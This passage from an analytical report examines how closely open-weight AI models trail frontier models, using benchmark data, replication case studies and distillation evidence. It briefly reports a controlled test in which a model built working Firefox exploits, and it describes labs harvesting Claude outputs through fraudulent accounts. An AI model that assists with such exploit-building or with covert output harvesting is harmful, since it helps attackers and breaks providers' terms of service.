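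Developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on similar questions, or by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. Frontier labs can do this too, so it distorts the measured lag only if followers do more of it. Epoch AI suspects that they do, because open-weight models tend to perform worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. The frontier gained about 1.1 points a month on the ECI between August 2025 and April 2026, so each point that open-weight models gained from extra tuning would have made the lag look about four weeks shorter.

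But tuning can't explain all of the followers' progress. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Missing results can make the lag look longer than it is. Epoch AI's data for the May estimate contain no ECI score for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, so the calculation could not count it as the best open-weight model even if it was. Epoch AI warned of a similar problem in October 2025, when it lacked enough results for several new open-weight models.

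All these estimates measure how long ago the frontier was at a follower's present level. A government preparing for misuse may care more about how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. The two periods are equal only if followers make that progress as fast as the leaders did.

Moonshot's models show how hard it is to predict the second period. They gained 3.4 ECI points between late January and 20 April 2026. At that rate, Moonshot would not have matched GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading model of late April, until late October. But when Kimi K3's weights came out in July, it was 95 days behind, so it had already reached the April frontier. The prediction would have been about three months too late, although part of the difference may come from switching to Raschka's index.

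### Models that outsiders cannot test

A frontier lab usually reaches a capability some time before anyone outside can test it. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too short, because the leading labs sometimes keep their strongest models private, whether for safety or to protect their business. Followers can also hold models back, which has the opposite effect:

true lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

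Suppose a frontier lab finishes a model in January and releases it in June. An open-weight developer matches it in August and publishes the weights immediately. Comparing release dates gives a lag of two months, but the open-weight developer was actually seven months behind.

Nobody outside the labs knows the typical values. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after announcing the model, which gives a minimum for one follower. Among the leaders, AISI notes that Mythos 5, the closed model in its latest comparison, is not Anthropic's most capable model. Some models may be missing from the measurements altogether. Epoch AI can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026.

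The measured lag may be the more useful figure for assessing misuse. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The true lag matters more for judging how far ahead the best model anywhere is.

If a rule limited releases but not training, followers could match the last public model within months. The measured lag behind public models would then shrink while the true lag behind unreleased models grew, and critics might wrongly conclude that the rule had let followers catch up with the frontier.

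### Whether followers would keep moving

A steady lag means that followers have been advancing as fast as the leaders, but not that they could do so alone.

The frontier accelerated during 2026, which partly tests whether open-weight models can keep up. The top ECI score rose from 159 in late April to 174 in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set the record that Bogaart and colleagues report. If the scores are comparable, that is about 2.2 points a month, twice the earlier pace. Open-weight models that kept improving at their own earlier pace would have been more than six months behind by mid-November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on Raschka's index, and AISI found little change in the lag on hacking, so the best open-weight models must have sped up too.

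The same lag fits two explanations. Followers may have sped up because they had better work to copy, which would point to a low independent rate. Or leaders and followers may both have gained from the same outside causes, such as more chips or AI tools that write code, in which case the independent rate could be high.

Mythos Preview offers slightly better evidence on whether Zhipu could catch up without the frontier labs' help. Zhipu could not simply buy access to the model, yet it had one with similar hacking skills within five months, so it evidently did not need general access to Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 had also made a jump, and any developer able to get an account could use it from 23 April. Anthropic had also announced publicly that an AI could build such attacks. A freeze of all the frontier labs would cut off both kinds of help.

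## How quickly outsiders have reproduced closed results

Replications show how far followers can get with only part of the help they now receive. In each of the six cases below, a company announced a result but at first withheld the model's weights, and outsiders later matched the result or came close.

| Original | What outsiders knew of the method | Copy | Time taken | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
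| GPT-2 (2019) | Paper, without training code or data | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | Similar on most tests |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Detailed paper | OPT-175B | 23 months | About equal |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Outline from a conference | RoseTTAFold | 7 months | Scored 80 against 90 |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Detailed paper | Boltz-1 | 6 months | Equal by its developers' account, weaker on antibodies |
| o1 (2024) | General approach only | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | Better on 5 of 11 tests |
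| IsoDDE (2026) | Results only | OpenDDE | 5 months | Equal by its developers' account, with a gap on their own chart |

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In early 2019, OpenAI published a paper describing a text generator called GPT-2. OpenAI worried about misuse, so it released small versions first and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It called this a staged release and said that malicious use of the smaller versions could change its plans.

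Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with transformers, tried to rebuild the largest version of GPT-2 that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that the project took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800, plus roughly a week on a cluster of AI chips that Google let him use for free. The cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

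Leahy first thought his model matched GPT-2, but when OpenAI helped him test it properly, it turned out to be far weaker. His correction, *Addendum*, compares the two by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard set of texts, GPT-2 scored 18.7 and Leahy's model 43.8. On another, they scored 8.6 and 109. OpenAI's paper had left out several training settings, so Leahy had guessed them. He thought the model's faults would be easy to fix, but he decided not to release it and stopped improving it.

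Two master's students at Brown University did better in August, about six months after OpenAI's paper, though they had no experience with language models either. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Google again provided the compute, which they value at about $50,000. They couldn't get answers from OpenAI's researchers, but they could reuse code and settings from Grover, a similar model that other researchers had already published.

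OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces what followed. DeepMind had a better model within seven months. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, also tried to copy GPT-3 but did not succeed.

Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3, followed by skilled staff, while data and ideas were fairly easy to get. He estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, could explain most of the saving. Including experiments and failed runs, he estimates totals of about $49 million and $6 million. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly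 built a comparable model on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they did not realize how useful it would be until OpenAI built one. He estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it after about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it addresses independent progress more directly than the replication times do. However, DeepMind and Google were the most likely to make the discovery, and a freeze of the frontier labs would stop them too.

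### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In late 2020 it won CASP14, a blind test of such methods, by a wide margin. DeepMind described the system's main design features at the CASP14 conference but did not publish the full method until July 2021.

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how a group led from the University of Washington used those hints. The group tried many ways of combining the features DeepMind had listed, including a two-track design that passes information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of distances between its parts. Their two-track version clearly beat the best earlier academic method. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates, which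 improved the results again. The third track was their own idea, and AlphaFold 2 handled the coordinates differently.

The resulting model, RoseTTAFold, came out seven months after the conference, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. Reading from a chart, Epoch AI puts its average accuracy score at 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that it needed about half as much training compute. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may account for part of the difference. Their laboratory had come second at CASP14, so they were unusually well placed to use the hints.

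AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024 and could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind described the method in a journal but didn't release the code until November, and then only for noncommercial use. According to MIT News, the restrictions started a global race to build a version that companies could use.

An MIT team released one of the first copies of AlphaFold 3 that November. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team's model, which started from AlphaFold 3's published approach, matched its accuracy. But on a benchmark called FoldBench, cited in the review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 placed antibodies correctly against their targets in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug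 discovery* (2026) still rates AlphaFold 3 above the Boltz models at predicting structure. The six months in the table are therefore the time it took to make a good copy, and matching AlphaFold 3 fully took longer.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the details of its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

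Raschka counts the 130 days from the preview of o1. OpenAI released the full version in December, about six weeks before R1. R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. To train it, DeepSeek gave its existing base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model produced 16 answers to each problem. Each answer earned one reward for being correct and another for setting out the reasoning and result in the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples to imitate.

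An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the model can change at each step. Suppose that only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. GRPO saves compute by dropping the second neural network that the previous standard method used to estimate how good an answer was.

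Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek combined 16 answers to each question. The model's responses became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But the responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It next trained the model on selected outputs and general writing tasks, followed by a second round of reinforcement learning.

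R1-Zero's success means that followers did not need to see o1's hidden reasoning. They needed a strong base model, plenty of problems with checkable answers and a suitable algorithm. DeepSeek had published its algorithm, GRPO, in 2024 before o1 appeared, so part of this work was independent of o1. But DeepSeek might not have committed as much effort to reinforcement learning if o1 had not shown how well it could work.

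Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the base models and is little guide to the cost of adding reasoning. DeepSeek put that cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These sums cover training but exclude most of the research behind it.

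R1 may also have learned from the output of OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, saw "substantial evidence" of distillation, though he gave no details. DeepSeek told its paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which would contain AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be certain whether R1 had been trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought other labs' replications showed that R1's training method probably works without them.

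Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. If so, a lab with enough compute and staff needed little more than the news that the method worked.

### A copy made without the method

The most recent case is also the one with the least disclosure. On 10 February, Isomorphic Labs (2026), DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced a system called IsoDDE. It published a 27-page report on the results but kept the model and method private. "We know nothing of the details," said Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who develops open versions of AlphaFold, in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Outsiders also could not train on IsoDDE's outputs.

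In July a group at Aureka AI Research released the code and weights for OpenDDE. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that OpenDDE predicts structures as accurately as IsoDDE, although the paper's chart of antibody results still shows a gap. Nobody outside Isomorphic can run the two systems side by side. OpenDDE also does only part of what IsoDDE does, and cannot yet estimate how strongly a drug binds to its target.

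Since Isomorphic had revealed so little, OpenDDE's developers worked from AlphaFold 3's published design. They tripled the width of its central component, which made that part take about nine times as much computation to run, and added some ideas of their own. They did most of the training on 400 chips, using data that other groups had described or released.

Other open models improved at about the same time. In March the OpenFold Consortium reported that its own model was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on many tasks. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* tested OpenDDE and two rivals, ESMFold2 and Protenix-v2, on FoldBench's antibody problems. The three models succeeded on 67% to 76% of them, compared with the 47.9% published for AlphaFold 3. On a harder set, OpenDDE and ESMFold2 still beat AlphaFold 3, but by a smaller margin, and Protenix-v2 fell slightly behind it.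 Tamarind sells access to such models, so it benefits when they do well, but it reports that many earlier claims to have matched AlphaFold 3 failed independent tests.

### How know-how travels

Epoch AI compares the effect of knowing that something is possible to the four-minute mile. Once one lab succeeds, others are willing to spend heavily on the same goal. They also learn which of many research directions to try first. GPT-3 seems to have had this effect on DeepMind and Google, and o1 may have had it on DeepSeek.

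Partial disclosure helps experienced groups most. Baek and colleagues built a strong model from a short list of design features, while Leahy had a whole paper but made mistakes with the settings it left out. The Brown students had no more experience than Leahy, but they had working code from a similar project.

Researchers pass on some of the missing detail when they talk to each other or change jobs. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that in Silicon Valley it is accepted that researchers chat with friends after work about their models' latest technical secrets. Companies also hire from each other. The description of Core Memory's interview with OpenAI's research chief, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), mentions "constant recruiting raids" on OpenAI's staff. Both channels probably help rival labs in California more than developers in China.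 Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI, and Lambert describes Chinese labs as learning from each other mainly by building on openly shared work. It is hard to tell how much any replication depended on such contacts, because people who pass on or receive secrets have little reason to say so.

Copying takes time through any of these channels. Epoch AI notes that a follower who learned a new method on the day of release might still need three months for a training run, while the leaders made further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a lot themselves.

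### How much of the progress was independent

The times in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because developers announce successful copies and seldom write about attempts they abandoned. The failures of Leahy and EleutherAI are known only because both worked in public. Early announcements can also be wrong, as Leahy's was, so the first claim of a match is a poor guide to when followers caught up.

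A replicator also has an easier task than the original developer. It knows that a solution exists and what score to aim for, and can stop when it gets there. The original developer had to choose the goal without knowing whether it was reachable, and spent resources on attempts that failed.

These cases mostly test the delay formula's assumption that followers keep their full speed until they reach the frozen level. The copies of o1 and IsoDDE give that assumption some support, since the leaders had kept their methods secret.

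The protein models also allow a rough estimate of how fast outsiders progress independently. After AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, open developers had no newer model from DeepMind or Isomorphic to copy. Isomorphic announced IsoDDE 21 months after AlphaFold 3. Open developers took 26 months to produce OpenDDE, and had to rebuild AlphaFold 3 in that time. If OpenDDE matches IsoDDE at predicting structure, open developers moved at about 0.8 times Isomorphic's speed.

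That figure is probably too high. Isomorphic may have finished IsoDDE well before announcing it, OpenDDE may still be behind, and OpenDDE's developers knew for the last five months what Isomorphic had achieved. Protein models also need far less compute than leading language models, and many organisations could obtain the 400 chips OpenDDE used. GPT-3 better shows what happens when compute is scarce. Even Meta, with a detailed paper to follow, took almost two years to produce a copy.

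## How much followers gain by training on leading models' outputs

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets followers learn from a leader's model even if they know little about how the leader built it. How much they gain matters for the independent rate, because if leaders stopped improving their models, followers would stop getting better answers to train on.

Distillation transfers less than copying a model's weights does. Anyone who obtains the weights has all of the model's abilities without training anything. A developer who distils needs its own base model to train on the leading model's answers, and that base model can learn only what the answers reveal, within the limits of what its network can hold.

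Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no teacher, so a model trained this way can surpass every existing model, but only if it sometimes succeeds during training. Suppose it gives 16 answers to each problem, as R1-Zero did, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being right. The model would solve only 1.6% of problems at least once, and it would learn nothing from the rest because all its answers to each of them would earn the same reward. If training on a teacher's worked solutions first raised the chance to 5%, the model would solve 56% of problems at least once.

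The two methods can also overlap. A follower can ask a leader's model to grade attempts by the follower's own model, or to write new problems for it.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking Anthropic's terms of service by collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies targeted Claude's strongest skills, including programming, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

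In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers, with campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. Alibaba ran the largest.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from its exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. The last column of the table applies that rate to the other developers. The results are very rough because exchanges vary in length.

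| Developer | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Moonshot | September, for May to July | 23 million | 180 billion |
| Alibaba | September, for May to July | 151 million | 1.2 trillion |

Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. By that standard, MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba had plenty of data, while DeepSeek's February total was small. But DeepSeek may have had other sources. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

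These counts measure how much data the companies collected, but they are weak evidence of how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for stricter chip controls. Some independent evidence supports the claim that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

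In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation, saying that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to develop Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Xia joked that completing the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days would be a world record.

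Xia's reply is weaker than it sounds, because Fable 5 first became public in June and developers mostly use distilled answers after pre-training, so Moonshot could have built most of K3 before then. But the accusation also lacked public proof. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to this lack and to K3's technical innovations.

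### How much compute distillation saves

In the clearest public example, which involves two Chinese companies, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on two tests of competition mathematics, AIME and MATH, and one of graduate-level science, GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
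| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more parameters in total, so even the largest student is a much smaller network than its teacher.

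How much scores drop with a smaller student depends on the test. Between the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the MATH score falls by only 1.5 points, but AIME falls by 17 and GPQA by 13. MATH is easy enough that most of the students score close to the maximum, which hides differences between them. GPQA questions have four options, so the smallest model's 33.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

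Estimates of the compute saved vary just as much. Epoch AI finds that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less to reach their MATH scores. A developer who wants only a narrow skill can therefore save far more than one who wants a model that is good at everything.

Evidence on broader ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI also assumes that OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56%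 of the time, though the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

One of these examples measures savings in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The leaders have at least ten times as much compute as many Chinese developers, so distillation would make up for only part of the difference.

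At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so a threefold saving in compute equals about five months of frontier progress and a tenfold saving about ten. Distillation alone could therefore explain why open-weight models now lag by as little as they do, but it may not, because followers also gain from their own research and from published methods.

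### Whether followers depend on it

Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of the three companies "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Three US agencies went further in a joint advisory, arguing that the scale of the campaigns since 2024 shows that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, CyberScoop reported. The case for slowing only American labs relies on some version of this view.

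Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, disagrees. In a June 2026 blog post, he says that Zyphra distils too, and accepts that answers from frontier models are useful early in training. But he argues that they help mainly at that stage, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. During that later training, he says, a model learns best from its own attempts, and training on another model's answers can do harm.

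According to Millidge, followers don't even need leading models' outputs to get started. R1-Zero began reinforcement learning without any worked examples. A developer whose model rarely succeeds can also generate many answers, keep the correct ones, train on those and repeat, though this takes more compute. In the earlier example, a model with a 0.1% chance of success needs about 1,000 attempts for each correct answer, compared with 20 for a model with a 5% chance.

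Millidge adds that human experts could replace the leaders' models as a source of training data. Western labs pay data companies billions of dollars for specialists in fields such as mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China also has plenty of such experts. He suspects that Chinese labs copy from models because it is much cheaper and easier than organising people. If so, losing access to the models would mainly raise their costs, which would hurt developers with the smallest budgets most.

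Anthropic's reports suggest that reinforcement learning depends more on the leaders' models than Millidge implies. He says the usual bottlenecks are building varied practice environments that a model can't cheat in and checking its answers reliably. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against written criteria and that Alibaba used it to help develop practice environments, so followers were getting help with the parts Millidge considers hard. They could use their own best models instead, though the results would probably be worse at first.

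The two sources of progress are hard to separate in Kimi K3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, concludes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is "nothing close to the whole story". He judges K3's post-training to be closer to the frontier than its pre-training. This fits with distillation having helped, since distillation contributes most after pre-training. But K3 was also exceptionally large for an open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

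Moonshot did a lot of the work on K3 itself. It reports that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces the gain to changes in how information moves through the network. For post-training, third-party notes on *Kimi K3* describe training on examples, then reinforcement learning to create nine specialist models, then distillation from several teachers. The teachers were apparently Moonshot's own specialists, so "distillation" in a Chinese technical report doesn't always mean copying from an American model.

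The 2.5-fold gain is close to the 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues assume for the whole field. If Moonshot could sustain that gain alone, its independent rate would be about 0.35 with fixed compute and higher if its compute grew. This estimate is probably too high, because Moonshot credits part of the gain to better data, which may include distilled answers, and it could also draw on other developers' published ideas.

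Mowshowitz relays a suggestion that K3 is weak at hacking because Fable refuses hacking tasks, which kept Moonshot from collecting good examples of them. If so, K3 depended on Fable for specific skills. But Anthropic's September report found that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Moonshot may also have left hacking out of K3's training data, as it says it did for K3.1 Pro.

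### Borrowing from Chinese models

American developers also learn from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a series of products that prominent American developers built on Chinese open-weight models. In March 2026, Moonshot confirmed, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the American company Cursor had built its programming model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Cursor, which had a commercial agreement to use K2.5, continued pre-training the model and then applied a large amount of reinforcement learning.

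Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, relied less on other models' outputs. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company pre-trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch but used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5. Raschka explains that the company used this data in the first stage of post-training. Most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

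That division of labour fits Millidge's account of distillation as a starting point. Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* reports that Inkling's average reward on reasoning tasks kept out of its training rose from 0.264 after the first stage to 0.356 at release, an increase of about a third. The figures don't show how Inkling would have done without Kimi's examples, or how much those examples had already raised the score.

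Some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may also have come originally from Claude, if Anthropic is right about Moonshot. Open-weight models can pass on a leader's abilities to developers who never had access to the leader's model, and would continue to do so after a freeze. But Cursor and Thinking Machines are followers too, so their borrowing is evidence that followers help one another, and weaker evidence about whether the frontier labs need Chinese work.

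### What would settle the dispute

If Millidge is right, losing better teacher models would cause a one-time setback and leave the independent rate roughly unchanged. A follower that had relied on a threefold saving in compute would have to make up five months of frontier progress by itself, which would take ten months at an independent rate of one half. In the worked example with a four-month lag, the delay in reaching a level twelve months beyond the frozen frontier would rise from 16 months to about 26.

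The dependence view implies a much longer delay if followers can't progress without a steady supply of better teachers. If they progressed at one tenth of the rate on their own, they would reach the same level more than nine years late. Mowshowitz leans towards a slow transition. He thinks Chinese developers deliberately follow the Americans, and that taking the lead would be difficult, expensive and "would take a while" even if America paused. His judgement is as much about strategy and organisation as about distillation, and he gives no figure.

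An experiment could distinguish between the two views. A developer would train two copies of one base model with the same total compute, giving only one of them a leader's outputs, and then train both at length with reinforcement learning. If the gap between them closed, distillation would have provided only a head start. The developer would need to repeat this over several generations of models, because a single comparison would measure the first setback from losing the leader's outputs but not the independent rate of continued progress.

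The main difficulty is finding a base model that was never trained on a leading model's outputs. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained some AI-generated text. According to Millidge, Microsoft recently and deliberately developed a model's reasoning without examples from other models, but he is moderately sceptical that it removed them all, since they are now widespread online. Training only on text from before 2023 would avoid most of the problem, but the base model would then have no information about recent events or software.

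If blocks on access to leading models worked, they could provide a natural experiment, because followers that depend on those models' outputs should fall below their earlier trend. But Anthropic counted far more exchanges from Moonshot between May and July than in its February report, so Moonshot evidently kept its access.

The models that Anthropic withheld from the public provide a better test of whether followers need leading models' outputs. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Yet Zhipu and Moonshot roughly matched these models' hacking skills within about five months, so they probably did not need the models' answers. Both companies could still have trained on the outputs of public models such as Fable 5. A stronger test would require all the frontier labs to keep their new models private for long enough that followers had no recent frontier model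 to train on.

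## What research without frontier-scale compute can achieve

If followers lost access to the leaders' models, they would have to find better methods themselves, with far less compute. The MIT paper *Meek Models* assumed that better algorithms help a developer with $1,000 as much as one with billions. Some of the same researchers have since tested that assumption, and their results suggest that small developers gain much less.

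### Which methods pay off at small scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate came from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models.

Both groups measure progress by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth as much compute as the old one.

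Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the 22,000-fold gain in small models. They ran ablation experiments, which swap one component for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They tested five kinds of component, including the rule for adjusting weights and the encoding that marks each word's position. Each gave a gain of less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

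The missing gain could come from scale-dependent innovations, methods whose efficiency gains grow as developers use more compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of many sizes using two designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the newer transformer. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can compare all the pieces at once.

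For both designs, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank as a power of compute. It shrank faster for the transformer (an exponent of 0.093, against 0.067 for the LSTM), so the compute saved by using a transformer depends on the target loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 units of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 units. On these fitted curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. A transformer with older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so the modern components seem to help about equally at every scale.

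The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that size and text should grow about equally. With 100 times the compute, a developer following the Kaplan rule would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, both would grow roughly tenfold.

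Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the Kaplan rule without training any models. They took DeepMind's formula for loss as correct, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

They put Kaplan's choices of N and D into this formula, then worked out how much compute the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss. For a budget of C floating-point operations (FLOP), the gain from switching rules is

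1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

This comes to 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21 and about 18 at 10^24. Small experiments would hardly have revealed the mistake, because the two rules perform almost equally well at that scale.

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain at a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as follows. Because the gains multiply, the last column shows each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

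| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues think better data or many small innovations could explain the gap.

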